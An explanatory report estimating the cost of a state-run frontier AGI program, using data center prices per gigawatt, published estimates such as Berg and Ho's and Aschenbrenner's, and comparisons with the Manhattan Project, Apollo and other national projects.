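# Cost and Feasibility of a Publicly Funded Frontier AGI Program

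## What would a state AGI program be, and what would it have to buy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every kind of cognitive work. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it with money from investors and from customers of their current models. Some people think a government should fund and run the effort instead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). How far the comparison with the crash program that built the atomic bomb holds depends on what the government would have to buy, at what price, and how often.

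A state AGI program here means a project to build frontier AI (models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached), up to AGI, in which a government pays, decides when training starts and stops, and acquires the model. Governments can have a lot of power over AI without meeting these three conditions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The government was acting as a regulator, since it had not commissioned the models and did not take possession of them.

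### Who would do the work

The definition does not specify how the program is organized. In a government laboratory, the state owns the site and the chips, and either employs the researchers itself or pays a university or company to run the laboratory, as it does at most US national laboratories. Such a laboratory would start with very little suitable hardware and would have to buy nearly everything. The government could instead hire a single company to build the model, much as it hires an aerospace firm to build a bomber, and the company would bring its own staff and know-how. It could also hire a consortium of companies, which would pool researchers and chips under government direction.

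The state could also nationalize a company. It would then get the staff who stayed, the computing capacity and the company's obligations, which can be enormous. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

The company could also stay private and work under compulsion. The US Defense Production Act lets the executive branch make firms accept contracts needed for national defense, and lets the president control how suppliers distribute essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use these powers to reserve computing capacity for the government's project, which would in effect ban frontier training anywhere else without nationalizing any company. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but whether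 it would work in practice is contested, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

The program's organizational form determines who buys the chips and may affect how soon they arrive. It has much less effect on how many chips the program needs, because a given training run takes the same amount of computation whoever owns the data center.

### Why frontier AI takes so much capital

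In a training run, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, using many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Researchers first test their ideas in smaller runs, and most of those experiments never become a product. Running the finished model for users is called inference. All three activities need the same sort of hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, power and money going into AI, notes that a single AI data center may be used for all of them.

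Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The split was similar in 2025. Using figures reported in the press, Epoch AI put Anthropic's expenses that year at $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for training compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and the remaining $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

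So a state program that didn't serve the public could save perhaps a third of such a computing bill, and probably less, since officials and the program's own researchers would still want to use the model. It would also give up revenue that could cover the whole bill. By Forlini's account, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing.

The bill also grows fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

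### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. For scale, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022 and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. A newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

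The largest AI data centers are measured by their electrical power, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. Quartz (2026) listed five AI data centers of at least that size due to start up during 2026. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

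The three units fit together as follows. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That makes roughly 900,000 per gigawatt. Chips in a real training run reach only part of their peak speed; suppose they manage 40%. Then one gigawatt delivers

900,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP per day.

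Such a site would pass the 10²⁶ line in a little over three days and reach about 3 × 10²⁷ in a hundred-day run. Newer chips do more computation per watt than OpenAI's 2025 mix, so a gigawatt site built today should be faster.

### The bill for one gigawatt

Published prices per gigawatt differ partly because the gigawatt may measure power for the servers alone, for all the computing equipment, or for the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI separates these nested categories in its work on power use. It estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power ($30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest), while the same site costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

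The most useful estimate for 2026, published by Epoch AI in May, is that a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front. It assumes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that works almost as a single computer. Epoch AI's notes on the model allow a rough breakdown. The whole site costs $8.5 billion a year once the purchase price is spread over the equipment's life. Servers account for 60% of that, or $5.1 billion. Each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, so the servers cost about $21 billion to buy. Similar arithmetic splits the remaining $17 billion into roughly $3 billion for networking (the switches and cables that let separate racks work on one problem) and $14 billion for the building, cooling and power supply, with small amounts for land and outside cabling. Rounding in the published inputs could move this last split by a few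 billion dollars either way.

Two other estimates start from the price of a rack. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). They put each GB200 rack at $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is physical infrastructure such as generators, transformers and cooling. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, put a one-gigawatt site at $47 billion, with 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, according to Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. His estimate is for the next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, which has begun shipping.

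| Billions of dollars per gigawatt | Epoch AI (GB200) | Bernstein (GB200) | Foxconn (Vera Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 24 | 20 | 32 |
| Building, cooling, power supply and other | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 38 | 35 | 47 |

(The splits follow from the published totals, rack prices and conversion factors. Epoch AI's hardware figure includes networking; the other two may count the links between racks in the lower row.)

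The estimates in the lower row barely differ. Nearly all the disagreement is about computing hardware, and most of that comes from the choice of chip generation. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a lower figure for construction, about $4 billion for a 400-megawatt American data center before hardware, or $10 billion per gigawatt. At the high end, Nvidia cited $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt in 2025. Bernstein's analysts thought Nvidia was looking ahead to later chips, and Foxconn's number for Vera Rubin has since come close to the bottom of Nvidia's range. A government placing an order now would want the newer chips, so $47 billion is a better planning figure than $38 billion, though it comes from a company that sells the racks.

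These costs don't include a power plant. Epoch AI assumes that the site draws all its electricity from the grid, and includes only the substations that connect it. A program that had to generate its own power would pay more.

### Running costs, and buying the chips again

Once the site is open, it costs surprisingly little to run. Epoch AI estimates $0.9 billion a year, most of it for electricity. It assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to electricity use, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to about 7 billion kilowatt-hours and $0.6 billion a year. Maintenance, technicians, taxes and water make up the remaining $0.3 billion. AI researchers are a separate expense. Foxconn's chairman gave a higher electricity bill of $1.3 billion, which would fit a site drawing a full gigawatt all year at about 15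 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Either sum is small next to the wear on the hardware. By the Foxconn chairman's reckoning, Mujtaba reports, depreciation runs at six times the power bill, or nearly $8 billion a year. If that applies to the $32 billion of racks, they last about four years. Nobody knows the right lifespan with much confidence, and it matters more than any other running cost. In Epoch AI's model the site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. (These yearly figures include a private company's cost of capital. A government borrows more cheaply, which would lower them somewhat but leave the purchase price alone.)

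More than half the cost of an AI data center goes into servers and networking equipment that must be replaced every few years. Dams and highways need repairs too, but most of their cost goes into concrete and earthworks that last for generations. If the building at Epoch AI's site lasts fifteen years and each set of servers and networking lasts five, the government pays $38 billion at the start, buys two more sets at $24 billion each, and spends $0.9 billion a year on operations. The total over fifteen years is about $100 billion, more than two and a half times the initial cost.

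Even this assumes that the site stays the same size, in which case it would soon fall behind the frontier. Old chips keep working, but competitors buy new ones, which give about 30% more computing per dollar each year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, their power needs every thirteen months and their hardware cost every year. Growth has recently been faster, with the record for computing capacity at a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a site that held the record on opening day would have about a tenth of the record capacity two years later. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year. A government could therefore buy its gigawatt, replace every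 chip on schedule and still not have a frontier program. One gigawatt is best treated as a unit of price, and published estimates of a program's total cost differ mainly on how many gigawatts it would need.

### Two ways to measure the burden

A billion dollars in 1944 and a billion in 2026 are very different amounts, so comparisons with past projects use spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The share is spending divided by GDP, both in the prices of the time. Epoch AI calculates this share for data center investment, using annual rates for both figures so that a single quarter can represent a year.

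Peak-year share is the cost in the most expensive year divided by that year's GDP, and it measures the project's largest annual burden on the economy. Cumulative share covers the cost of every year, either by adding the yearly shares or by dividing the total cost by a single year's GDP. Over a few years, the two methods give similar results. A program that spends $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion over five years in a $32 trillion economy, about the size of the American one today, has a peak-year share of 0.125% and a cumulative share of 0.31%. If the same $100 billion were spread evenly over twenty years and GDP stayed constant, the cumulative share would not change, but the peak-year share would fall to 0.016%.

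Estimates of AI spending as a share of American GDP differ in what they count, so the numerator needs checking each time. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at about 3% of American GDP for 2026, counting worldwide spending of close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI also puts AI data center investment at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of that year, but this figure covers only investment inside the United States and, for computers, only the amount above the pre-boom trend.

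When equipment wears out this fast, a cumulative share of GDP also depends heavily on the year chosen to stop counting. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site costs 0.12% of today's GDP if the count stops when the site opens, and about 0.31% if the count runs for fifteen years.

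## What have published estimates said it would cost?

The US-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI but named no budget. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a Hyperdimensional essay on the proposal, offers a guess of "conceivably hundreds of billions of dollars" over a few years and expresses surprise that the commission explained so little.

Published estimates range from about a billion dollars to more than a trillion, largely because they price different things. The lowest figures cover one training run and include the cost of the chips only for the part of their working life that the run uses. Woodward and Rogoyski use Epoch AI's cost trend and expect the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 on that basis. They also estimate that research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model. The larger estimates mostly leave out staff costs.

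A government with no chips would have to buy the whole cluster, the set of chips wired together to train one model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), part of his essay series Situational Awareness, that the cost of the whole cluster is the relevant figure for companies too. He says nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and developers also need it for test runs, failed runs and other models. The useful estimates for a state program are therefore those that cover the cost of a cluster or several years of chip purchases.

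### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

The most detailed estimate starts from the money. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a study for Epoch AI, didn't ask what AGI would cost. They took two budgets from history and worked out how much computation each would buy. The Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4% of GDP, which they convert to $122 billion a year today. NASA at the peak of the Apollo program took 0.8%, or $244 billion. They then supposed that the government spends the larger sum every year for three years, $732 billion in all, and puts every chip it has bought into a single hundred-day training run at the end of 2027. Their formula is

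0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Step | Running result |
|---|---|
| $244 billion × 0.8, the share for hardware | $195 billion a year |
| × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar | 4.3 million H100-equivalents in the first year |
| × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²), three years of purchases | 17 million H100-equivalents |
| × 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at peak speed |
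| × 0.4, the share of peak speed that training reaches | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| × 2, for lower-precision arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The price in the second line works out to about $45,000 per H100. That is well above the $25,000 Aschenbrenner uses for the bare chip, so it presumably also covers the server and some networking. The 1.3 is the yearly improvement in computing per dollar. The final factor of 2 assumes that the developers train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the operations each chip can do per second and therefore the size of the run.

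The 0.8 share looks a little high. In Epoch AI's later model of a one-gigawatt site, computing hardware makes up slightly less than two-thirds of the purchase price. A two-thirds share would reduce the run to 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a small correction for this subject.

Everything in the study's formula scales with the budget, so a program with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would reach about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The study's headline result requires a budget on the scale of the Apollo program, although its title refers to the Manhattan Project.

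Berg and Ho checked this with a second method. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and used the trend in Nvidia's sales to project further American purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together, this hardware would equal 27 million H100s, which they convert to roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP over a hundred days. Private buyers would have bought these chips anyway, so this version of the project depends on the government pooling them. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP falls between the two methods' results and is about 500 times the computation in the largest training run known when they wrote.

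The second answer doesn't follow from the assumptions of the first. With the same 40% of peak speed and the same 8-bit arithmetic,

27 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

To reach 3 × 10²⁹, the chips would have to run at about 64% of peak. The corrected figure agrees with the headline figure, so the error matters little. The cost estimate is less reliable. Berg and Ho conclude that the project would take a smaller share of GDP than NASA did under Apollo, but they describe the $230 billion as covering hardware alone. If that is right and hardware is 80% of the total, the full cost is nearly $290 billion a year.

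They acknowledge that they don't model the effect of the government's own orders on chip prices, which could be large. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour's use of an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, even without a state program in the market. If hardware prices rose by that much, the $732 billion would buy a run of about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

They also concede that a war over Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made, might prompt a national project and could also cut off its hardware. They point out that developers scale up through a series of experiments and smaller trial runs, which take time regardless of funding. Their formula doesn't account for this, because it assigns every chip to the final run. If half the chips were used for research during those hundred days, the run would be half the size.

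Berg and Ho's forecast that Americans would own 27 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 has turned out too low. Epoch AI later counted about 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and found that the world's stock had tripled in a year. If it has tripled again in 2026, the world now has around 60 million, more than twice the forecast for American owners.

### Why 7.4 gigawatts is too low

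Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need only 7.4 gigawatts. Their notes list the inputs: a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, cooling and other overheads add 10%, chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and utilization is 0.4. At the H100's own efficiency the total would be

27 million × 1,275 watts × 1.1 ≈ 38 gigawatts.

Multiplying by 0.4 gives 15 gigawatts. Using newer chips about twice as efficient as the H100, a reasonable average for chips bought between 2025 and 2027, lowers that to 7.4 gigawatts. Without the 0.4, the chips would have to be five times as efficient as the H100 to reach 7.4 gigawatts, which would take nearly five years of improvement at 40% a year. The estimate therefore appears to assume that chips computing at 40% of their peak speed draw only 40% of their full power.

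A chip that does 40% of its theoretical arithmetic spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, but it keeps drawing power while it waits. Removing the 40% factor gives about 18.5 gigawatts, a figure recalculated from the inputs in Berg and Ho's notes and not published by them. Average consumption would be lower, about 13 gigawatts at the 71% load in Epoch AI's model, but the grid connection would still have to handle the peaks.

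Data on the world's existing chips support the higher figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the global total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that they need over 10 gigawatts of power. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 18 gigawatts.

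The correction barely changes the total cost. Berg and Ho priced the gas-fired generation for their project at about $8 billion, so two and a half times as much would cost $20 billion, compared with $732 billion for everything else. But the correction weakens their finding that chips would run short long before power did. They reasoned that 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants already due in 2027 could supply the whole project at a single site, but a program that needed 18.5 gigawatts would require more than twice that capacity.

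### A trillion dollars by 2030

Aschenbrenner's older, simpler estimate starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he takes to be equal to about 10,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, with chips making up half the cost of a cluster, that comes to $500 million. He then assumes that the computation used in the largest training runs keeps growing about tenfold every two years. That gives a cluster of a million H100-equivalents in 2026, costing tens of billions of dollars and drawing one gigawatt. The 2028 cluster has 10 million and costs hundreds of billions, and the 2030 cluster has 100 million and costs more than $1 trillion.

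At his starting prices, 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $5 trillion. He assumes that computing per dollar improves by 35% a year from 2024, which lowers the cost to about $830 billion by 2030. New power plants could account for the rest of the $1 trillion. He allows one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, so the 2030 cluster would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. This allowance is deliberately crude. He expected developers to use any efficiency gains to compute more rather than to cut their power use.

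The row for 2026 has held up well. Epoch AI forecast that the year's most powerful data center would be xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's gigawatt campus in Abilene costs $32 billion. Aschenbrenner's estimate for the whole industry was too low. He guessed that AI investment would be about $500 billion in 2026, and it is close to twice that.

The later rows are harder to judge. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to have about 5 million H100-equivalents and cost more than $100 billion when finished in September 2027, which would approach his 2028 figure. The trillion-dollar cluster would have to be twenty times as large as Fairwater about three years later.

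People often quote the trillion as Aschenbrenner's price for AGI. In fact he thinks it pretty likely that a cluster of about $100 billion, or less, will be enough. The trillion-dollar machine is for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or for AGI if it proves harder than he expects. He also expects the government to step in at around the cheaper stage: in *IV. The Project*, another essay in the series, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The two prices differ by a factor of ten, and he offers no calculation to decide between them. (There is room for doubt even about what a given cluster can do. Using newer data, Berg and Ho find that a data center of the size expected for roughly 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he estimated.)

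### Sharing the cost, or denying that it is large

The only costed proposal for an international project is in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a Cambridge paper that first circulated widely in 2025. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies pool money with private companies and train frontier models together. To show why, he sets out costs by model generation, from GPT-2 to a hypothetical GPT-8. (The labels refer to sizes, not to the products OpenAI later sold under those names.) Each generation costs about ten times as much as the last, and each generation's cluster costs about ten times as much as its training run.

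He estimates that a cluster for the GPT-6 generation would have a million H100s and cost $10 billion to $100 billion. A GPT-7 cluster, which he places around 2030, would have 10 million to 30 million H100s and cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. It would train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the amount Berg and Ho hoped to reach three years earlier. A GPT-8 cluster would cost over $1 trillion.

These ranges are wide enough to be safe, but they are not much of an independent check on the other estimates. Belfield took some of his figures from press reports about a planned $100 billion cluster and says that the whole set is consistent with Aschenbrenner's. His power figures are inconsistent because of the mixture of sources. His GPT-6 and GPT-8 clusters need one kilowatt per H100. At that rate, the 10 to 30 million H100s in his GPT-7 cluster would need 10 to 30 gigawatts, but he gives 3 to 8.

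He compares the allied project itself to the F-35 fighter program, which the United States runs with allied governments as partners. The F-35 program cost about $400 billion at the start, which he considers comparable to the cost of building and operating a cluster capable of a 10²⁹ FLOP run. He calls the $400 billion research and development, but it is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet. His figure is lower than Berg and Ho's $732 billion for a slightly larger run, but the analogy is too rough to show which is right.

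The partners in his project would pay in stages. They would first commit to buying the next generation of chips and train one frontier model as a pilot. Every year or two after that, they would decide whether to pay for the next generation. This avoids a huge initial investment, as he points out, but his table implies that each new stage costs about ten times as much as the one before. A government that joined to fund its share of a $50 billion cluster could soon have to decide whether to fund its share of a $500 billion one. He ranks the allied arrangement as the least feasible of the three he compares, behind the private and national ones.

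He also mentions a possible fallback for allies that Washington shut out. The European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, in an effort modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. At today's prices, that would buy two or three gigawatts of data center capacity.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, treats cost as much less of an obstacle in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, its January 2025 memo to the president. It wants several AGI "moonshots" at once, including a "world-class" cluster on a military base near the capital under a general's command. It argues that the country can have more than one such project "at an affordable cost" because AGI "is not a pure hardware game".

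The memo gives no sum and no number of chips, so readers cannot check its use of the word "affordable". The largest federal effort it mentions is a $2 billion campaign by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a single gigawatt would now cost about twenty times as much. The Special Competitive Studies Project also asks for a national infrastructure bank to bring in private capital and reduce "reliance on limited federal funds", which suggests that it expected the cost to strain the budget.

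The argument about hardware has some merit. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But the companies closest to AGI have benefited from those algorithms all along and have still kept multiplying their spending on chips.

### The bill in late 2026

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
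| Berg and Ho, Manhattan Project share | Three years of spending | $366 billion | 9 million H100-equivalents |
| Berg and Ho, Apollo-era NASA share | Three years of spending | $732 billion | 17 million H100-equivalents |
| Aschenbrenner, likely enough for AGI | One cluster | About $100 billion or less | Not stated |
| Aschenbrenner, 2030 | One cluster | Over $1 trillion | 100 million H100-equivalents |
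| Belfield, GPT-7 generation | One cluster | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 10–30 million H100-equivalents |
| Belfield, F-35 comparison | Building and operating one cluster | About $400 billion | Enough for 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Several projects | No sum given | Not stated |

All of these estimates predate Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which a program starting now would buy, so the cost is worth re-estimating from the price of one gigawatt.

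That price has changed during 2026. In June, analysts at Bernstein estimated $47 billion for a gigawatt of Rubin racks, according to 卜 (Bu), in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. They assumed about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, plus $15 billion for the building, power supply and cooling. In October they cut the estimate to $39.5 billion, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (East Money) reported in *海外研选* (2026), mainly because they now expect the fast memory beside each processor to cost $30.60 per gigabyte instead of $48. They also stopped counting some external storage as part of the rack, though a buyer would still have to pay for storage.

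A reasonable central estimate for late 2026 is $40 billion per gigawatt, though the program might pay $47 billion if memory prices rose again. OpenAI and its partners in the Stargate project plan to spend more. They announced $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

A gigawatt of Rubin chips also does more computation than a gigawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell. By Bernstein's figures, a Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell rack. But it draws more power, so a gigawatt supports about 3,600 Rubin racks, compared with the roughly 5,900 Blackwell racks implied by Bernstein's 2025 figures. Rubin therefore provides about 2.1 times as much computation per gigawatt. OpenAI's mostly Blackwell fleet had roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025, which suggests about 1.9 million for Rubin.

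That puts the price at around $21,000 per H100-equivalent, building included, and Epoch AI's forecast for Fairwater implies nearly the same. (It also means that Berg and Ho's 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 14 gigawatts even if every chip were a Rubin, still almost twice their figure.)

The remaining choice is size, and the table gives four options. The purchase price is based on $40 billion and $47 billion per gigawatt. The yearly cost, which includes the purchase, is based on Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, or $13 billion if the chips last only three years.

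| Aim of the program | Gigawatts | Purchase price ($ billion) | Yearly cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine for one frontier training run in late 2027 | 1.3 | 52–61 | 11–17 |
| The capacity of OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2026 | 5.5 | 220–260 | 47–72 |
| OpenAI's planned capacity at the end of 2027 | 12 | 480–560 | 100–160 |
| Berg and Ho's run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 15 | 600–710 | 130–200 |

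The first row uses Epoch AI's projection that the largest training run in late 2027 will use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. This is a minimum, because a program with only that much computing capacity would have none to spare for experiments. The next two rows use outside forecasts and OpenAI's internal plans, which Epoch AI collected. OpenAI's planned capacity is given only as "low double-digit" gigawatts, which could mean 12. A program that didn't serve models to the public could perhaps need a third less capacity. Matching OpenAI's research capacity at the end of 2027 would then take about 8 gigawatts, or $320 billion to $380 billion.

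The last row is cheaper than Berg and Ho would have expected. They budgeted $732 billion for 17 million H100-equivalents, but the same capacity would cost about $360 billion with Rubin chips. These figures don't account for the effect of the program's own orders on prices. Hardware is about two-thirds of the cost of a site, so if those orders raised hardware prices by 30%, every purchase price in the table would rise by about a fifth.

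The cost depends most on the number of gigawatts. The purchase price rises nearly twelvefold from the first row to the last. Bernstein's two prices for the same gigawatt differ by less than a fifth, and the shorter chip life raises the yearly cost by about half. The technical choice with the largest effect is using 16-bit arithmetic, which would double the figures in the last row.

The program's power needs depend on how much computation AGI takes, which nobody knows, and on how long the government has to keep up with private companies while it finds out. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in power, tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Even if growth slowed to a factor of 2.5 in the year after OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts, a program trying to match it would need 30 gigawatts, which would cost about $1.2 trillion.

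Progress in algorithms, by contrast, lowers the cost. If the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, after two years a developer could match the model from the last row with an eighth of the computation. That would take about 2 gigawatts and $80 billion, provided that somebody else had paid for the research and the government could obtain it.

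## How large were the Manhattan Project, Apollo and other national efforts?

The most widely used comparison of the two programs is Stine's 2009 report for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion over five fiscal years, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. In its most expensive year, each program took about 0.4% of GDP, which was 1% of federal spending for the Manhattan Project and 2.2% for Apollo.

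The shares of federal spending differ because the government was much larger in wartime. Federal spending reached 42.7% of GDP in 1944, and the bomb was a modest part of it. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost in 1996 dollars at $20 billion for the bomb and $64 billion for tanks. Radar also cost more than the bomb, about $3 billion compared with $2 billion in dollars of the time, according to *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011).

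Stine dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, which can't be right. Her two percentages imply that federal outlays were about 40% of GDP. That fits fiscal 1944 or 1945, but by fiscal 1946 the country was demobilizing and outlays had fallen to about a quarter of GDP. Brookings says spending was highest in 1944, and Statista puts the monthly peak in the middle of that year. Before 1977 the fiscal year ran from July to June, according to the White House's *Introduction to the Historical Tables* (2026), so the monthly peak fell on the boundary between fiscal 1944 and fiscal 1945. At 0.4% of GDP, the peak year cost about $0.9 billion.

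Monthly spending provides a rough check on the project's peak-year share of GDP. It reached $100 million by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A year at that rate would have cost $1.2 billion, or 0.55% of GDP, so the true peak-year share can't have been much above 0.5%.

### Why published shares conflict

Apollo's share of GDP is variously given as 0.4%, 0.7% and 0.8%. The highest figure covers all of NASA, including planetary probes, satellites and aeronautics research unrelated to the Moon landings. NASA's spending peaked at $5.9 billion, or 4.41% of the federal budget, according to lovemoney's *What NASA really costs the US government and how that has changed* (2022). GDP in fiscal 1966 was $757 billion in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Historical Tables*, which makes NASA's share 0.78%. Berg and Ho used this percentage for the larger of their two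 budgets.

Stine's 0.4% is too low for a different reason. She took her costs from a table on a NASA history site. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, used NASA's budget submissions to show that the table omits nearly $1 billion of direct costs and all indirect costs, such as building the space centers in Houston and Florida and paying NASA's own staff. His total is $25.8 billion, within 2% of the figure NASA gave Congress in 1973.

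Apollo's peak-year spending was about 0.5% of GDP. Raising Stine's peak-year figure in proportion to Dreier's larger total gives 0.52%. A second estimate gives a similar result. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the peak year at about $42 billion in today's money, roughly a seventh of the whole program. A seventh of the program's $25.8 billion total is a little under 0.5% of 1966 GDP.

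The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives a longer list of national projects in *Just how much are we spending on AI?* He describes his figures as peak single-year spending and puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP. But that is the project's entire $2 billion cost divided by 1945's GDP of $221 billion, which is double the peak-year share. His 0.7% for Apollo rests on $59 billion in 2025 dollars, which is about what NASA's entire spending of $5.9 billion would be after sixty years of consumer price inflation.

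### Highways, a fighter and the railroads

Spending on the interstate highways probably peaked somewhere near 0.6% of GDP. The Federal Highway Administration's final estimate, made in 1991, was $129 billion for the whole system, which took about 35 years to build. That averages under $4 billion a year, or about 0.6% of GDP in 1964. Tunguz puts the interstates at 2.0% of GDP that year, or about $13 billion, but his figure probably covers all public spending on roads. The federal government paid about 90% of the interstates' cost.

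The F-35 fighter is a useful modern comparison because its large total cost is spread over decades. The Pentagon is spending roughly $400 billion on it over more than forty years, from 2001 into the 2040s, an average of about $10 billion a year. Even spending one and a half times that average in a single year would be less than 0.05% of today's US GDP.

The railroads are the main example of a national network that private investors mostly paid for, with help from federal land grants. Tunguz puts them at 6.0% of GDP in 1870. He lists his sources but doesn't show the calculation, and several other rows of his table are off by a factor of two or more, so his figure is safe to use only for the general point that railroad building took a much larger share of the economy than any of the government projects here.

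Stine's third case is federal research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s. By her count, it cost more than Apollo, but the spending was spread over 35 years.

| Project | Years | Cost at the time ($ billion) | Cost in 2026 dollars ($ billion) | Peak-year share of GDP | Peak-year share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 5 | 2.2 | 33 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
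| Apollo, Stine's count | 14 | 19.4 | 150 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Apollo, Dreier's count | 14 | 25.8 | 200 | About 0.5% | About 2.8% |
| All of NASA, 1960–1973 | 14 | 49.4 | 370 | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | 35 | Not given | 180 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
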